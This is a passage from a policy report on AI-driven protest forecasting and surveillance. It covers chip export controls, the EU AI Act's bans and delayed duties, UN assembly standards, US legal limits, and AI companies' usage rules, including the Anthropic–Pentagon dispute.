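In July 2024 the department proposed extending its licence requirements to facial recognition systems designed for mass surveillance or scanning crowds, and to any item on its control list sent to police and other security bodies in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The second measure would have mattered more for protest forecasting, because it depended on the customer rather than on whether a product was specially designed for surveillance. The department does not appear to have adopted either proposal. Akin Gump's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5*, a law firm's note from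 November 2024, describes the European catch-all as one of the few areas where EU controls go further than American ones.

Chinese police had already obtained American technology, according to a 2025 Associated Press investigation. The agency reported that IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, to design policing systems in 2009. Agents later sold IBM's i2 analysis software to Chinese police, including in Xinjiang. One of those agents, Landasoft, copied the software as the basis for a predictive policing platform in Xinjiang. As late as 2022, Dell and its then subsidiary VMware sold storage and cloud software in Xinjiang and Tibet to police or to organisations that supplied police with data.

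IBM said it had no record of i2 sales to Xinjiang's police, and most of the companies that replied said they had obeyed export laws. If they did, the sales were legal and better enforcement would not have stopped them. The United States restricted exports of crime-control equipment to China after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, but police can also build surveillance systems from general-purpose storage and database software, which is not crime-control equipment in the ordinary sense.

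### The argument for chip controls

The American chip controls have a different main aim. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes it in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can use to develop frontier AI, which has military and economic consequences. Benson and Goldstein, the Vanderbilt researchers who examined Geedge's files, argue that the controls also slowed predictive surveillance.

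They argue that profiling a whole population takes a great deal of computing power, and that American controls helped make that power scarce in China. They say the scarcity then pushed Geedge towards methods that predict less, and that the delay is worth having because democratic countries can use the time. The evidence that the shortage affected Geedge is its researchers' 2024 notes on the lack of chips and their later turn to knowledge graphs.

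Whether the first premise holds depends on whom the police want to profile. If one advanced chip can process 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and each person's daily records contain 2,000 tokens, the chip could process the records of 432,000 people a day. It would need about half an hour to process a day's records for 10,000 petitioners, but doing the same for a billion internet users every day would take about 2,300 chips running around the clock.

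These figures are invented, and a larger model or longer records could easily raise the number of chips tenfold, but the contrast would remain. Chip controls can do very little about software that starts from a police list, as much Chinese police software does. They matter more for a company like Geedge, which wanted to search a whole population.

The evidence of a slowdown comes from one company's files. A comparison with a similar company that had plenty of chips would be much stronger evidence, but Benson and Goldstein don't have one. Their broader claim that the controls were "quietly suffocating" Beijing's surveillance ambitions goes too far, because one company's difficulties cannot show how police across the country were affected.

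Chinese companies also have ways around the controls. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports signs that leading Chinese models were trained on Nvidia chips that the United States bans from China, possibly in data centres abroad, but doesn't describe the signs. Companies can also use Chinese chips, which had come to dominate the Chinese market, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

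Models with downloadable weights may do the most to weaken the argument for chip export controls. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. A surveillance company that downloads a free model avoids the expense of training one from scratch and needs chips only to adapt and run it.

Benson and Goldstein accept that Beijing will find workarounds and that denying it chips is not a permanent solution. They argue that controls are still useful because a delay gives democratic countries time to secure their own networks, remove hidden access from Chinese-built systems, pass laws and learn to counter mass data collection.

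This is a reasonable answer to the objection that controls eventually fail, but only if governments use the time. The researchers do not estimate how long the delay lasted or compare its value with the cost of the controls. Most of the measures they list would also protect people in democracies. A petitioner in Tianjin would gain only from the delay, but the software that scores petitioners there probably needs few advanced chips.

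They also argue that allowing chip sales to ordinary Chinese companies would indirectly help surveillance, because every chip sold to one part of the economy frees capacity elsewhere. That is plausible in a state-directed economy, but the state could also have moved chips to Geedge during the shortage, and the company's notes suggest it did not move enough.

### The H200 and Beijing's response

The United States began to relax its controls in January 2026, when it agreed to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. The chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, where they are made, and the government collects a 25% tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the US export control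 bureau, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, three people told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). At the time, Beijing was preparing to allow limited purchases. Analysts in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said it wanted to ease a temporary shortage of chips for training models while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

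According to James, China approved the first deliveries in August but required import licences and made companies keep most of their US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting cited by AsiaOne.

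On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

These events complicate the case for stricter American controls. Benson and Goldstein warned that conditional sales were weakening a constraint on Chinese surveillance, but by late 2026 Beijing was keeping hundreds of thousands of H200s out of the country. If a chip shortage was still limiting predictive surveillance, China was partly responsible for it. The Chinese government nevertheless objects to the controls. Asked about reports that a Chinese university had bought several H200s despite the restrictions, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security,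 according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet instead of importing one. The United States tightened its rules on this practice in November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, said the new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

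The rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned operations.

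"Significant" means more than 12 million points on the American scale of processing performance, in total across one data centre or several linked ones. An H200 chip scores about 15,800 points, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. In the invented example, that many chips would be enough to process the daily records of more than 300 million people. The threshold may hinder a company training a frontier model, but a surveillance company could do a great deal with less computing power.

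The same rule formally withdrew an American control on some AI model weights, which the government had announced in January 2025 and then declined to enforce. Restoring the control would do little about models whose weights are already public, because people can download them without a sale or shipment that the government could block.

### Wassenaar and the code of conduct

Much of the European list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 governments agree on weapons and dual-use items to control. They added intrusion software and network surveillance systems in 2013. The arrangement is not legally binding, and each government decides how to enforce it. China does not take part. Members decide by consensus, so any of them, including Russia, can block additions. SIPRI thought in 2024 that political divisions made members unlikely to add phone-hacking tools soon.

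The Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative produced a voluntary code of conduct in March 2023. The United States and 24 other governments, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Bulgaria, endorsed it, promising to consider human rights when they license exports and to share information about risks. Human Rights Watch has criticised Bulgaria's export licences for a period of years ending in 2023, the year it endorsed the code. The code has no inspections or penalties, so a government can remain an endorser without refusing any sales, and the list of endorsers is weak evidence of who still follows it.

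### What the controls miss

Advice is harder to control than equipment, because a consultant can show police how to combine hotel records with train bookings without exporting a listed product. This design work can matter more than the servers. The Associated Press's account of IBM and Huadi describes an example. European rules require licences for some technical assistance, and the American proposals of 2024 would have extended the restrictions on Americans' support for foreign security services.

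The largest gap is that many governments buy from companies at home or in countries that don't share these rules. Tianjin's police bought from Hikvision, and Moscow's metro used software from Russian companies. Western controls can affect such systems only through imported parts. When a supplier leaves, a government may just buy elsewhere, as Pakistan did when it switched from Canada's Sandvine to Geedge. Andirin and colleagues' model implies that a government that loses its means of prevention might turn to suppression.

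Export controls are most likely to work when only a few companies can make a product and their governments cooperate, as with the most advanced chips. Forecasting protests from public posts, however, doesn't require rare equipment or a foreign supplier.

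## Legal and technical safeguards on domestic use

Export controls don't cover software that a police force builds itself or buys at home. Limits on its use have to come from domestic law, human rights treaties or the companies that supply the AI. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has the most detailed rules, but they mainly restrict predictions about individuals, and forecasts about a city or a square are almost unregulated.

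### What the AI Act bans

The Act bans a few uses of AI, imposes duties on others that it calls "high-risk", and leaves most alone. It prohibits selling or using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their behaviour or movements.

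The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, list nationality, place of birth, number of children and level of debt as examples of such characteristics. The ban also applies when software matches a particular person to a general profile, such as that of a typical gangster. But police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Software that rated a man as a likely arsonist because he was 22, unemployed and in debt would be illegal. Police could use software to help assess his involvement if they had already found petrol bombs in his car.

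The ban leaves a large gap for protest. It covers predictions of criminal offences, and joining a peaceful march is normally legal, so the ban does not normally cover software that predicts who will march.

A separate ban on "social scoring" may fit better. It applies when an AI system scores people over time on their social behaviour or characteristics and the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to worse treatment in an unrelated context. The Commission's guidelines exempt police scoring if the data are relevant to fighting crime and the treatment is proportionate. Detaining someone to keep them from a lawful march would probably meet neither condition. On this reading, an EU police force could not use software like Tianjin's, which scores petitioners, to decide whom to stop from travelling to a protest.

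That reading is untested. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no authority had announced any enforcement action over the bans a year after they took effect.

### Limits on facial recognition

The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. A court or independent authority must normally approve the use first. The preventive detentions in the Moscow metro would not qualify, because police were looking for people who had protested before.

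The Act gives police more freedom to use the technology on recorded footage, a use it treats as high-risk. Once the duties for such systems take effect, police looking for a particular suspect will have to request approval beforehand or within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a suspect from facts linked to the offence. They may not search footage indiscriminately, without any link to a crime. A force could still use the technology to find people who looted a shop during a march, as French police say they did in October 2026.

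### Duties postponed to 2027 and 2030

In the European Union, companies that make high-risk systems must test them for accuracy, keep logs and design them so that a person can oversee them. Public bodies must assess the systems' effect on fundamental rights before using them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

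| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on crime prediction from profiles, social scoring and most live facial recognition | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for new high-risk police systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for public authorities' high-risk systems already on the market by then | 2 August 2030 |

The longer deadline covers every copy of the same version of a program, including copies sold later. If a company sells one copy to a police force in November 2027, it can sell the same version to other forces in 2029, and none of them has to meet the duties until August 2030. A significant change to the design would end the exemption. Companies therefore have a reason to start selling products before the first deadline and to change them as little as possible afterwards.

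### The national security exclusion

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used for national security, whether by a public body or a private company, according to *Recital 24* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A product sold for ordinary policing also falls outside the Act when used for national security, according to the passage reproduced by DATUREX.

Governments often describe protest as a security threat, so a ministry that wanted to score activists could give the job to its intelligence service or argue that the police were doing national security work. The European Convention on Human Rights would still apply, since it also covers security services, but a person who did not know about the score would have difficulty bringing a case.

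### Three examples under the Act

The Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May and has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). Examples in *Law Enforcement*, a Commission guide from the AI Act Service Desk, help show how the Act would treat three kinds of system.

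Suppose a program forecasts a 70% chance of a protest in Lyon on Saturday. None of the bans applies, because the forecast is not about a person. The guide says that software predicting where and when burglaries are likely is not high-risk unless it links the prediction to identifiable people, and the same reasoning covers a protest forecast. The police could close the city centre based on the forecast without incurring any duties under the Act.

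Suppose a program gives an activist a score of 80 out of 100 because she has attended four marches and has friends who were arrested. If the score is meant to predict that she will commit violence, the ban on crime prediction probably applies. If police already have evidence that she is preparing an attack, the system is high-risk but legal. If the score predicts only that she will attend a march, the ban on crime prediction does not apply, and whether the ban on social scoring applies would depend on what police did to her. The guide also classifies software that monitors posts and flags users as possible extremists as high-risk, not banned. A police force that described activists as possible extremists might therefore be able to keep scoring them if it met the duties for high-risk systems.

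The third system is a camera that raises an alert when a crowd gathers. Under the guide, software that predicts overcrowding is not high-risk, and neither is software that detects unusual movements without identifying anyone. If police added live facial recognition to the camera, the ban would apply unless they could rely on an exception. The change might need only new software, so an inspector would have to examine what the system does as well as where the cameras are.

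### The human rights test for stopping a protest

The law on assembly covers what the AI Act leaves out by limiting what the authorities do with a forecast. Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects peaceful assembly. *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly* (2020), from the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interprets this right as protecting people before they gather. It covers planning a protest, publicising it and travelling to it, the activities that preemption targets.

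A government that restricts an assembly has to justify the restriction on three grounds:

- **Legality.** A law must authorise it, and must be precise enough for people to know what they may do.
- **Necessity.** It must answer a pressing social need, such as public safety, and be the least intrusive measure that would work.
- **Proportionality.** The harm to the right must not outweigh the benefit.

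A turnout forecast alone does not meet this test. If police think 10,000 people will probably march, they have a reason to redirect traffic, not to ban the march. A forecast of violence would be more relevant, but the Committee expects the authorities to assess the particular assembly and treats a ban as a last resort. It also says that isolated violence by some participants does not make the whole assembly violent. If police expect 50 people in a crowd of 10,000 to attack shops, they should first consider guarding the shops, changing the route or arresting the 50.

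The Committee is even stricter about detaining people in advance. Police need proof that a person intends to commit or incite violence at a particular assembly, and other measures must clearly be inadequate. A risk score doesn't prove intent, and even if half the people above some score went on to be violent, half of those detained would be innocent. The Committee also says authorities may not make people promise to stay away from future protests, as police did with some of the people they detained in the Moscow metro.

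Preventive detention can still be lawful. In *S., V. and A. v. Denmark* (2018), which the Committee cites, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Danish police could hold football supporters for more than seven hours to prevent a fight. But the police in that case were responding to violence planned for that day, and a score based on someone's past protests does not show that the person is planning violence.

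The Committee says that monitoring social media to learn who will attend a protest can violate privacy even when the protest is in public. It calls for independent scrutiny of decisions to collect such data. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights goes further, recommending that states ban indiscriminate surveillance of protesters and allow targeted surveillance only on reasonable suspicion of a crime or a specific threat to national security, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Impact of new technologies on the promotion and protection of human rights*.

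In 2024 the UN special rapporteur on freedom of assembly published a model protocol that turns these standards into practical guidance for police before, during and after a protest. It starts from the duty to help peaceful protests take place, so police who followed it would use a forecast to plan for a protest.

The general comment and the protocol are not binding, and the Committee cannot force a state to follow its advice. In 2024 the Committee called on the United Kingdom to end facial recognition at protests and to release and compensate anyone detained for assembling peacefully (Human Rights Tracker, *ICCPR concluding observations 2024, paragraph 53*, 2024). China signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it, so the petitioners in Tianjin cannot rely on it.

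### American limits

The First Amendment gives Americans strong protection against a ban on a march or prosecution for calling for one, but much weaker protection against surveillance that leads to no action. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that people could not sue over an army programme that monitored lawful political activity merely because its existence discouraged them from speaking out. They had to show a specific harm or the threat of one. Someone named in a secret forecast but not yet approached by police would face the same difficulty.

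The federal rule on criminal intelligence files, 28 CFR Part 23, applies earlier. Agencies that run shared intelligence databases with certain federal funds may keep information on a person only if they reasonably suspect that person of involvement in crime. They may not keep information about someone's political views unless it relates directly to that crime, and they must review or delete each record within five years. An agency that follows the rule cannot build a database of everyone who attended a march. But the rule covers files on people and organisations, so it does little to restrict general bulletins like the one in Philadelphia or tips that officers have not yet checked.

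Court orders in particular cities have sometimes worked better because a judge can enforce them. In 1978 the city of Memphis agreed to a federal court order that barred its police from gathering political intelligence. Forty years later a judge found that the police had violated the order, in part by using a fake Facebook account to follow activists, and appointed an independent monitor.

New York's police follow similar rules, known as the Handschu guidelines after a 1971 lawsuit. In 2016 the department's inspector general examined a sample of investigations into political activity and found that more than half had continued after their authorisation expired, which nobody outside the department could have discovered without access to the files.

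Some cities also require elected officials to approve surveillance technology before police use it. San Francisco passed such an ordinance in 2019 and banned its agencies from using facial recognition. The next year, police used a business association's cameras to watch live as people protested the killing of George Floyd, without asking the city's elected board for approval. Activists sued, but a judge ruled for the city in 2022, relying on an exception for technology that police had used before. In 2024 voters loosened the ordinance to let police try out new technology for a year before seeking approval. Such ordinances make purchases public, but local politicians and voters can weaken or repeal them.

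### Rules set by AI companies

AI companies can refuse to serve customers who want to monitor protest. Like the EU bans, OpenAI's usage rules of October 2025 prohibit social scoring and predicting crime solely from someone's traits. The rules would prohibit much of what Guizhou Normal University proposed to do with OpenAI's GPT models.

In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users were writing code and sales material for a social media monitoring tool. The users claimed that the tool sent Chinese security services live reports about protests in Western countries, but OpenAI could not verify this. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning another user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who had asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The proposed system would have compared travel bookings with police records,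 much as older Chinese police software does.

OpenAI's disclosures show what some officials and contractors want from language models, but they are weak evidence that bans stop anyone. The monitoring tool seems to have run on a version of Llama, a model whose weights Meta lets people download, so its makers could keep using it after losing their ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI also reports only the cases it notices and chooses to publish, so outsiders can't tell how many other such accounts there were.

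Company rules are harder to maintain when the customer is the company's own government. Anthropic wanted assurances from the Pentagon that it would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. It said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that it had no interest in it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the law had not kept up with AI. He argued that the government can already buy records of people's movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

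The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree partly about who should set the limits on government. The Pentagon says elected officials and the law should, which is reasonable, since few people would want a company's terms of service to decide defence policy. But *Laird v. Tatum* helps explain Anthropic's concern, because surveillance can be lawful, or at least impossible to challenge in court, and still discourage people from protesting. The dispute was about surveillance in general, not protest forecasting.

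The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts a company's role in defence work. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

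### Matching safeguards to the steps of preemption

Each safeguard acts on a different part of the process, from collecting data to intervening.

| Safeguard | Step | Evidence so far | Role of independent courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data early | Data | Little | Useful for enforcement |
| Ban on scoring individuals | Forecast | None from enforcement of the EU bans by early 2026 | Needed if police ignore the ban |
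| Independent audit | Forecast and decision | Audits have measured accuracy and found broken rules | Not essential, but auditors need access |
| Telling people that software flagged them | Decision | Its absence has made complaints harder to prove | Needed to act on a complaint |
| Court approval | Decision | Little for protest forecasts | Essential |
| Remedy for people detained | Intervention | Mixed: some success in India, none found in Russia | Essential |

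Audits are the safeguard with the best evidence. MITRE's scoring of EMBERS showed how often the system's warnings were right, and the New York inspector found investigations that should have ended. Both auditors had access to records that outsiders did not. Neither audit shows that police behaved better afterward. An accurate forecast can still lead to an unlawful arrest, so auditors would also need to examine what officers did with the warnings.

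Deleting old data limits the harm that a future government or a careless officer can do with it. If the Moscow metro had deleted passengers' faces every evening, police could not have shown Sergei Pinchuk photographs of his earlier journeys. They could still have stopped him, because his face would have remained on the watch list. A camera that counts people without storing their faces is a stronger technical safeguard because it leaves no record to misuse. However, someone has to check that the software works that way.

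Notice and logs make the other safeguards usable. Without them, people have to hope that judges will infer what police did, as judges did for Nikolay Glukhin. Police could reasonably delay notifying a suspect while they investigate a planned attack, but that justification ends once the protest is over and they have found no crime.

Court approval and remedies depend most on judges who are willing to rule against the government. India's Supreme Court did so the day after the October lockdown, while OVD-Info knew of no such ruling for the people detained in the Moscow metro. Even willing judges may act too late. Police held Luba Krutenko for about three hours on Victory Day, so a release order the next morning would not have helped her join a protest that day. For detentions this short, requiring a judge's approval first would protect people better than a right to sue afterwards.
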